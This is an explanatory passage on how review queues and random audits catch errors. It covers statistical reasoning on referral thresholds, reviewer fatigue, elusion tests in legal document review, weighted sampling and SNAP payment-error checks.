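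Systems that combined doctors and models beat either alone. But as more cases went to doctors, performance improved up to a point and then declined. The doctors did better than the model only on cases where the model was unsure. Both did better on the easier cases, where the model made fewer mistakes than the doctors.

Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of the cases it is least certain about, and doctors are wrong on 20% of them. Sending 100 of these cases to doctors removes ten errors. If both are wrong on 15% of the next group, referring those cases leaves the expected number of errors unchanged. If the model is wrong on 4% of the cases it is most certain about and doctors are wrong on 10%, referring 100 of them adds six errors. More review therefore lowers combined accuracy once the reviewer is worse than the detector on the added cases, even if the reviewer is better on average.

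Referring a case to a reviewer helps only where the model's chance of being wrong is above s/(r + s), where r is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer and s is the chance that the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one. If r is 70% and s is 10%, that limit is 12.5%. A doctor who diagnoses every case from scratch will sometimes be wrong where the model was right, so s can be large. A reviewer who sees the model's answer and overrules it only on clear evidence would have a lower s, but probably also a lower r because of automation bias.

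The best share of cases to refer to doctors varied widely. On cases from familiar hospitals, one model did best when doctors took 40% and another when they took only 5%. These shares came from results on 278 test patients, so they are not reliable settings for a clinic. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the best systems scored about 4% higher on F1 than either doctors or models alone, with doctors reading a quarter of the cases. Konuk and colleagues found that the best share was generally higher for new hospitals and machines.

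The study also combined judgments that doctors had already made. The doctors hadn't worked through a queue of the hardest cases or seen the model's answer, so neither fatigue nor automation bias caused the decline, though either could make it start sooner.

### Time per case and fatigue

A manager can increase the review budget by hiring people or by asking the same people to read faster. Faster reading may lower r. Suppose the moderators in the running example double their budget to 2,000 outputs without working longer hours, and the second thousand contains 70 errors. The outputs they review now contain 320 errors instead of 250, but they will correct fewer than the original 200 if r falls from 80% to below 62.5%.

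*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how detection changes with effort, though its reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked draft financial briefs, with a fixed number of lookups for each. Each lookup showed one line of a company's accounts, and nine covered every line. Of the 25 faulty drafts at each setting, the model caught none with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

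These rates imply that thorough checks catch more errors when the ranking is good, while skimming more outputs catches more when it is poor. Suppose a team in the running example can make 9,000 lookups, enough to check 1,000 outputs completely. In a random sample, complete checks would catch 50 errors. With three lookups per output, the team could cover 3,000 outputs and catch 72 of their 150 errors, and with one lookup it could cover 9,000 and catch 144 of 450. With the ranked queue, complete checks would catch all 250 errors in the first 1,000 outputs. Three lookups per output would catch at most 240, even if the first 3,000 outputs contained every error. The calculation ignores the time it takes to open each case, and human reviewers may not follow the same curve.

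Long sessions seem to hurt screeners' performance less than expected. The European Union limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which screeners kept up their performance for a full hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month study at a European airport, screeners' hit rate fell over time only when they had to analyse many images per minute.

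Radiologists mostly improved as they worked through a batch of mammograms, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. The paper contrasts them with radar operators, whose detection declines over time. Radar operators must catch a signal before it disappears, while radiologists can look at a mammogram for as long as they need. This suggests that a forced pace is more dangerous than a long shift. A daily review quota can force the pace even without a time limit on each case.

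### Remedies people have tested

**Hiding the answer.** Reviewers can judge a case before they see what the machine decided. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It also cites evidence that the machine's explanations can worsen over-reliance, unless checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. But hiding the answer has drawbacks. In the Stockholm study, radiologists without AI found 23 more cancers but recalled 71 more healthy women, and took an average of 21 seconds per case instead of 13. A reviewer also has to read a chatbot's answer to check it, although the system can still withhold its confidence or an automated grader's verdict.

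**Planting known errors.** Many airports project fictional weapons onto about 1% to 4% of real baggage images, which makes targets more common and shows how many each screener finds. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A tenth of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts, and giving feedback after each, made the students more likely to find the ordinary Ts, without a significant rise in false alarms.

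In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. An organization would therefore have to know what its missed errors look like before it could plant useful examples. Planting would probably help reviewers least with rare errors of an unexpected kind.

Planted errors also use up reviews. If they took a sixth of the moderators' 1,000 reviews, as they did in the students' experiment, the last 167 outputs would drop out of the queue. With a yield of 10% at that point, the moderators would lose about 17 errors, and r would have to rise from 80% to about 86% to compensate. Planting fewer errors may still be worthwhile to measure r. Buser recommends about 100 planted threats per screener for a reasonably reliable score, which means 5,000 images if 2% contain one. The planted items also have to look real. Buser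 cites a study in which a third of the projected images did not, so screeners may have learned to spot the fakes instead of the threats.

Several other remedies failed. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the search task, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues add that it made no difference to give searchers live feedback on which parts of a display they had not yet looked at.

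If two reviewers each find 80% of errors independently, together they find 96%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the true gain is smaller. Becker and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive on whether double reading reduces the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

A second reading also uses time that could go to another output. If the moderators read 500 outputs twice instead of 1,000 once, even independent reviewers would correct more than 200 errors only if those first 500 contained at least 209 of the queue's 250 errors. Double reading is easier to justify when errors are concentrated at the top of the queue or when r is low. A team can also reserve it for the riskiest cases, much as the software in the MASAI trial decided which scans needed a second radiologist.

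## Estimating the errors left among unreviewed cases

When the moderators in the running example finish, they know they have found 250 errors, a yield of 25%. They can't calculate their capture, because they don't know how many errors the other 9,000 outputs contain. Capture is 50% if those outputs contain 250 errors and 10% if they contain 2,250, and the moderators would see the same results in either case.

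This problem arises whenever a system's own output determines which cases people check. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias, because patients who test positive are more likely to get the follow-up examination that shows whether the test was right. Machine-learning researchers call it the selective labels problem. Cancer screening programmes can partly correct for it because missed cancers are eventually diagnosed, but many review queues have no similar way to discover missed errors later.

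A review queue can have a high yield but a low capture. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 outputs in a queue are errors, and so are 2,100 of the 9,000 outputs that nobody reads. The yield is 90%, but the team catches only 900 of the 3,000 errors, a capture of 30%. Retraining the review score on the team's labels may not help, because the training data won't include any kind of error that never reaches the queue.

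Reviewers' impressions of how much they have found are unreliable. Cormack and Grossman, in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, cite a study by Blair and Maron in which people searching for documents stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but had found only 20%. Some teams instead stop after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row, such as 50 or 200. According to *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), this rule often misses many relevant documents or saves little work. When reviewing a detector, a run of correct outputs shows that errors have become scarce at that point in the ranking, but errors the detector made with high confidence may be much further down.

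### Checking a random sample

Moderators can estimate the number of missed errors by checking a random sample of the unreviewed outputs. Suppose they draw an audit sample of 300 from the 9,000 unreviewed outputs and find 9 errors. That 3% error rate suggests 270 missed errors in total. If the review caught 250 errors, its estimated capture is 250/(250 + 270), or 48%.

Nine errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, runs from 1.6% to 5.6% for the error rate. This corresponds to between about 143 and 504 missed errors, and a capture between 33% and 64%. If the moderators had checked 1,200 outputs and found 36 errors, the interval for capture would still have run from 40% to 56%, and the audit would have taken more reviews than the original queue.

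Errors can remain among the unreviewed outputs even when an audit finds none. If a share p of these outputs is wrong, the chance that n random checks all miss the errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n after a clean audit. After 300 clean checks, the rate could be 1%, or 90 errors among the 9,000 unreviewed outputs. If review had already found 250 errors, it would have caught at least 74% of the total. If it had found only 10, it could have caught as little as 10%.

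These intervals assume that the auditors make no mistakes, but people tend to overlook errors when they are rare, as they are in an audit sample. If the auditors found only 70% of the errors in the sample, the 9 they found would imply about 13 in the sample and 386 among all the unreviewed outputs. Capture would then be 39% instead of 48%.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have argued about audit samples for more than a decade. In an American lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the documents relevant to the other's requests, and a company may have to search millions of emails to find them. Software ranks the documents, people read those near the top, and the rest form a discard pile. If every document counts as irrelevant until someone reads it, the relevant documents are the errors. Lawyers call capture "recall" and the residual error rate "elusion". In an elusion test, reviewers read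 a random sample of the discard pile and count the relevant documents.

In a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck, a court-appointed official worked with the parties on an order that required the plaintiff to redo some of its search and run an elusion test, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. According to the decision, published by FindLaw, the plaintiff sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. This suggests that the search missed about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% interval from roughly 135 to 1,800.

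The sample size was probably chosen deliberately. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion within two percentage points at 95% confidence, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field. That margin can be far too wide when relevant documents are rare. If 1% of a collection is relevant, even an elusion rate of 0.5% means that the review has missed about half of the relevant documents.

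Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn against reading 3% elusion as 97% recall. In their example, a million documents include 100,000 relevant ones, and the review discards 900,000 documents with an elusion rate of 5%. It has therefore missed 45,000 relevant documents, and its recall is only 55%. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.)

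An elusion test also leaves out the relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* argues that the test can overestimate recall for this kind of workflow, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. Suppose the moderators in the running example overlooked 50 of the 250 errors in their queue. From an audit of the unreviewed outputs alone, we would estimate that they had corrected 200 of 470 errors, or 43%. Adding the 50 overlooked errors lowers this to 38%.

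Courts have nevertheless found the test useful. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a ruling that the test was a reasonable and proportionate way to look for documents that the agreed keywords missed. The other side would receive any relevant documents in the sample and could use them to ask for a further search.

### Testing until the result is good enough

Legal teams often decide when to stop reviewing by using an elusion test, which checks a random sample of the unreviewed documents for relevant ones. If the sample contains few enough, they stop. If it doesn't, they add the sample to the software's training data, review more documents and test again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, object that this gives the review repeated chances to pass by luck.

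Suppose 1% of the discarded documents are relevant and a team stops as soon as a sample of 100 contains none. A single test has a 37% chance of passing. If the team tests five times and the reviewing between tests leaves the rate at 1%, the chance that at least one test passes is about 90%. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, describe the same bias when developers keep training a classifier until it first reaches a target on a test set. They recommend finishing the classifier, then choosing the test sample size, and testing only once.

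Lewis and colleagues avoid repeated tests by drawing the random sample first. Reviewers read random documents until they have set aside a certain number of relevant ones. The ranked review then starts separately and stops once it has found enough of the documents in that set. The table gives how many it must find for 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.

| Relevant documents in the random sample | Number the ranked review must find |
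|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 158 | 135 |
| 457 | 380 |

As a check on the first row, if the review had found only 80% of all relevant documents, the chance that it had found all 14 in the sample would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%.

A team could use the same method to measure error capture. With a 5% error rate, it would take about 280 random checks to collect 14 errors and 600 to collect 30. The larger sample can require less review in total, because a team that has to find all 14 errors may have to read almost to the end of the ranking to reach the last one. On one of the nine topics that Lewis and colleagues tested, the largest amount of review in any of 100 runs was 14 times as high with 14 sample documents as with 30. The smallest sample required the least review for documents about Algeria, which made up only 0.24% of the collection, because finding each one at random meant reading about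 410 irrelevant documents.

### The dispute over rare documents

Reviewers disagree about whether elusion tests work when relevant documents are rare. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* favours them in that situation because a random sample of the whole collection would contain too few relevant documents to estimate recall well. An elusion test is easier to carry out and interpret.

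Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, replies that the saving reduces the test's power, its ability to pass a review that is good enough. To estimate recall within about five percentage points, reviewers need roughly 400 relevant documents chosen at random, which means reading about 40,000 documents if 1% of the collection is relevant. A test that passes only if the discard sample contains no relevant documents requires reading only about 1,200 documents. It will rarely pass a review whose recall is below 70%, but it is also more likely to fail a review than to pass it unless recall is above 94%.

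Dimm proposes testing in stages, with limits chosen so that repeated testing doesn't raise the overall risk of a wrong decision. Reviewers first find 25 relevant documents by random sampling. In one version, they accept the review if it had found at least 24 of these and reject it if it had found 14 or fewer. Otherwise they continue to 50 relevant documents, then 100, 200 and finally 400.

The table compares the three methods for a collection in which 1% of documents are relevant. The last column gives the chance that a review with 85% recall passes when the minimum is 70%. The 16% follows from Dimm's formula.

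| Test | Random documents to read | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 relevant documents | 40,000 | Over 97% |
| No relevant documents in the discard sample | About 1,200 | 16% |
| Several stages | 2,500 to 40,000 | Over 97% |

The staged test needs fewer relevant documents to confirm a review with higher recall. It needs about 50 on average at 90% recall, compared with 272 at 75%.

When relevant documents are rare, it is also risky to estimate recall by dividing the number found by an estimate of the total. *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (e-Discovery Team, 2012) discusses this method. *Adventures in Predictive Coding* (OrcaTec, 2013) reports two random samples from the same collection of 699,082 documents, which gave estimates of 928 and 1,773 relevant documents. A review that found 650 would have a recall of 70% by the first estimate and 37% by the second. Lewis and colleagues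 note that the method can even give a recall above 100%.

### Sampling more where errors are likely

An audit can give some outputs a higher chance of selection than others. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the outputs into groups, samples each group at its own rate, and scales each group's result up to the group's full size.

Suppose the 9,000 unreviewed outputs in the running example consist of 1,500 with fairly high review scores, including 150 errors, and 7,500 with low scores, including 100 errors. The best way to divide 300 checks is to use about 103 on the first group and 197 on the second. The estimate is then as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 380. The gain is modest because 100 of the errors are scattered among the 7,500 low-scoring outputs.

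Weighted sampling gives each output its own chance of selection. An error found in the sample counts as 50 errors if it had a 2% chance of selection, and as 10 if it had a 10% chance. The sum of these counts is an unbiased estimate of the total number of errors as long as every output that might be wrong has some chance of selection. Metzger weighted the sample of Pali translations on the same principle.

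Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, prove that if the error probabilities are calibrated, the best sampling weights for estimating a total are proportional to their square roots. An output with a 16% chance of being wrong should then be twice as likely to enter the sample as one with a 4% chance. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities themselves would make it four times as likely and would leave outputs with low scores almost unchecked. The occasional error found among those outputs would then receive a very large weight in the estimate. The paper's method, SUPG, also draws a tenth of the sample uniformly from all cases, in case the scores are badly wrong.

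Kang and colleagues developed SUPG for finding rare items, such as video frames with hummingbirds, when people can label only a limited number. The user sets a target for recall or precision, and the method looks for a score cut-off that meets it. The simplest approach is to label a random sample and pick the cut-off that reaches the target on that sample. In 100 trials with a target of 90%, this approach missed the precision target up to 75% of the time and the recall target up to 50%, depending on the data. Recall was sometimes as low as 20%.

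A cut-off that only just meets the target in the sample can easily miss it in the full data, and choosing the best of many cut-offs makes a lucky result more likely. The problem is worse when the items are rare. One test set had 50 hummingbirds among 50,000 photographs, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain one on average. SUPG allows for chance by using a stricter target for the sample, and its failure rate stayed within the guaranteed 5%. The guarantee relies on a large-sample approximation, but Kang and colleagues found that it worked with more than 100 labels.

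Old labels can be misleading, however many there are. Kang and colleagues chose a cut-off for 95% recall on a fully labelled set of photographs, but recall fell to 54% when they applied it to photographs with added fog. SUPG met the target because it used new labels from the foggy photographs.

### Combining human and automated checks

A language model can check far more outputs than people can, but its mistakes would bias the estimate. Prediction-powered estimation uses a random human sample to correct for them. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, study how to divide the work. When people check a simple random sample, the estimate is:

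error rate = model's average verdict on all outputs + average of (human verdict − model's verdict) in the sample

Suppose a model checks all 9,000 unreviewed outputs and flags 330 as errors. People audit a sample of 300 of these outputs and find 9 errors, while the model flags 11 in the same sample. The model's overcount of 2 in the sample scales to 60 across all 9,000 outputs, so the corrected estimate is 330 − 60 = 270 errors.

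This matches the estimate from the human sample alone, but it may be more precise. If 7 of the model's 11 flags were among the 9 real errors, its labels would differ from the human labels on 6 of the 300 outputs. The margin of error would then be about 17% narrower, as if people had checked about 440 outputs instead of 300.

The gain disappears quickly when errors are rare. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the model's verdicts help only if their mean squared difference from the human verdicts is smaller than the variance of the human verdicts, with a small allowance for cost. For yes-or-no verdicts, that difference is the share of outputs on which the two disagree. With an error rate of 3%, the variance is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. A model that agrees with people on 97% of outputs has a mean squared difference of 0.03, so it would not help. Calibrated probabilities work better than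 yes-or-no verdicts because their mean squared error never exceeds the variance.

If V is the variance, E is the mean squared difference, and one human check costs k times as much as a model check, the best share of outputs for people to check is:

√(E / (k(V − E)))

If the expected squared difference between the model's label and a human's (E) is 0.01, the variance of the human labels (V) is 0.029, and a human check costs 100 times as much as a model label, people should check about 7% of the outputs. If the model's mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of output, people should check each kind at a rate proportional to the square root of its expected squared difference. Estimating that difference requires some human labels first.

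### How much of the budget to spend on audits

Every random check uses time that could go to the ranked queue. Suppose the moderators keep their budget of 1,000 reviews but move the last 300 from the queue to a random audit. If those 300 places in the queue have a yield of 10%, the moderators miss 30 errors there and find about 9 in the audit, so they correct about 229 errors instead of 250. In return, they get a rough estimate of their capture and a few examples of what the queue misses.

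They could instead make 30 random checks a day, which would give them the same sample in ten days and reduce the errors they correct by only about two a day. This is usually better if the outputs change slowly, but the ten-day average will hide a sudden change, in which case a larger one-off audit makes more sense.

An organization that has never audited its unreviewed outputs should devote more of its review budget to random audits at first, because the results could change how it uses the rest. If the audit finds many errors of one kind, the team can give outputs of that kind higher review scores. If the error rate among unreviewed outputs is close to the rate among the last cases reviewed from the queue, the ranking adds little at that point, and replacing those last reviews with random checks would catch almost as many errors.

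### Flags and ordinary checks in food assistance

States audit a random sample of households each month in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. Auditors go through the files, interview people again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves.

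Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used these audit records to simulate three ways of checking cases before payment. In the first, reviewers look only at discrepancies that an AI system has flagged. In the second, they check parts of each case, such as earned income, starting with the cases that a statistical model considers most likely to contain an error. The third combines the two, with reviewers going through all the flags first and then making ordinary checks on cases without flags.

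No state has tested the AI system in the simulation, and its success rates are assumptions. It flags 80% of the errors detectable from the documents, and 80% of its flags are correct. It can't detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned. A reviewer spends 5 minutes on a flag and corrects a real error 80% of the time. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting every error in that part.

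By Chohlas-Wood's calculation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above 6%. The table shows how many each approach could bring below that level.

| Assumptions | Flags only | Ordinary checks only | Flags, then ordinary checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can also detect unreported information | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 | 25 |
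| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| Ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time | 19 | 27 | 27 |

Under the main assumptions, four out of five flags are correct, but flags alone leave eight jurisdictions at or above 6%. A state that looked only at its flags would see a high yield but miss the errors that don't show up in the documents. The random audits reveal those errors because auditors collect new information.

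Where both approaches reached the target, ordinary checks alone still typically took about seven times as long as ordinary checks combined with flags. The ratio fell to 2.8 when ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time, so part of the advantage comes from assuming that flags are quicker to check and easier to correct.

The simulation may also overstate how many errors ordinary checks correct. It gives them a 50% chance of correcting unreported income, although a reviewer who looks only at the documents would often have no more evidence of it than the AI system. The starting error rates are generally a few percentage points below the official ones because the public records leave out ineligible households. The ordinary checks follow the risk ranking, so the results support reviewing unflagged cases but don't show how well a random audit would find errors.

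### What operators publish

The share of flags that reviewers confirm is a yield, whether the flags concern videos, card payments or an AI model's activity. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. TikTok's figure measures precision, so it doesn't count violations that the automated moderation missed.

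A fairly small audit could provide the missing estimate of how many violations remain online. TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos that users published in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose moderators watched 10,000 random videos from those still online and found 10 violations. That would suggest that TikTok missed 42 million violations and caught about 82% of the total, if all the removals were correct. The 95% interval for the share caught would run from 71% to 89%. Rare but serious violations would be harder to audit, since a sample of 10,000 might contain none of them.

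Appeals provide labels for some removed videos, but users decide which removals to contest. In the same quarter, the videos TikTok reinstated after appeals equaled about 3% of its removals. The true share of wrongful removals could be higher, because some users don't appeal. A platform could estimate that share by having moderators check a random sample of removals, including uncontested ones.

Banks find out about some missed fraud when customers report it, but reports can take weeks to arrive. Suppose a bank stops 100 fraudulent payments in a month and misses another 100, and customers have reported 60 of the missed payments by the end of the month. The bank appears to have caught 100 out of 160, or 63%, and this figure falls to 50% only after the other 40 are reported. A fair comparison between months has to allow each the same time for reports to arrive. Even then, the comparison leaves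 out fraud that customers never notice.
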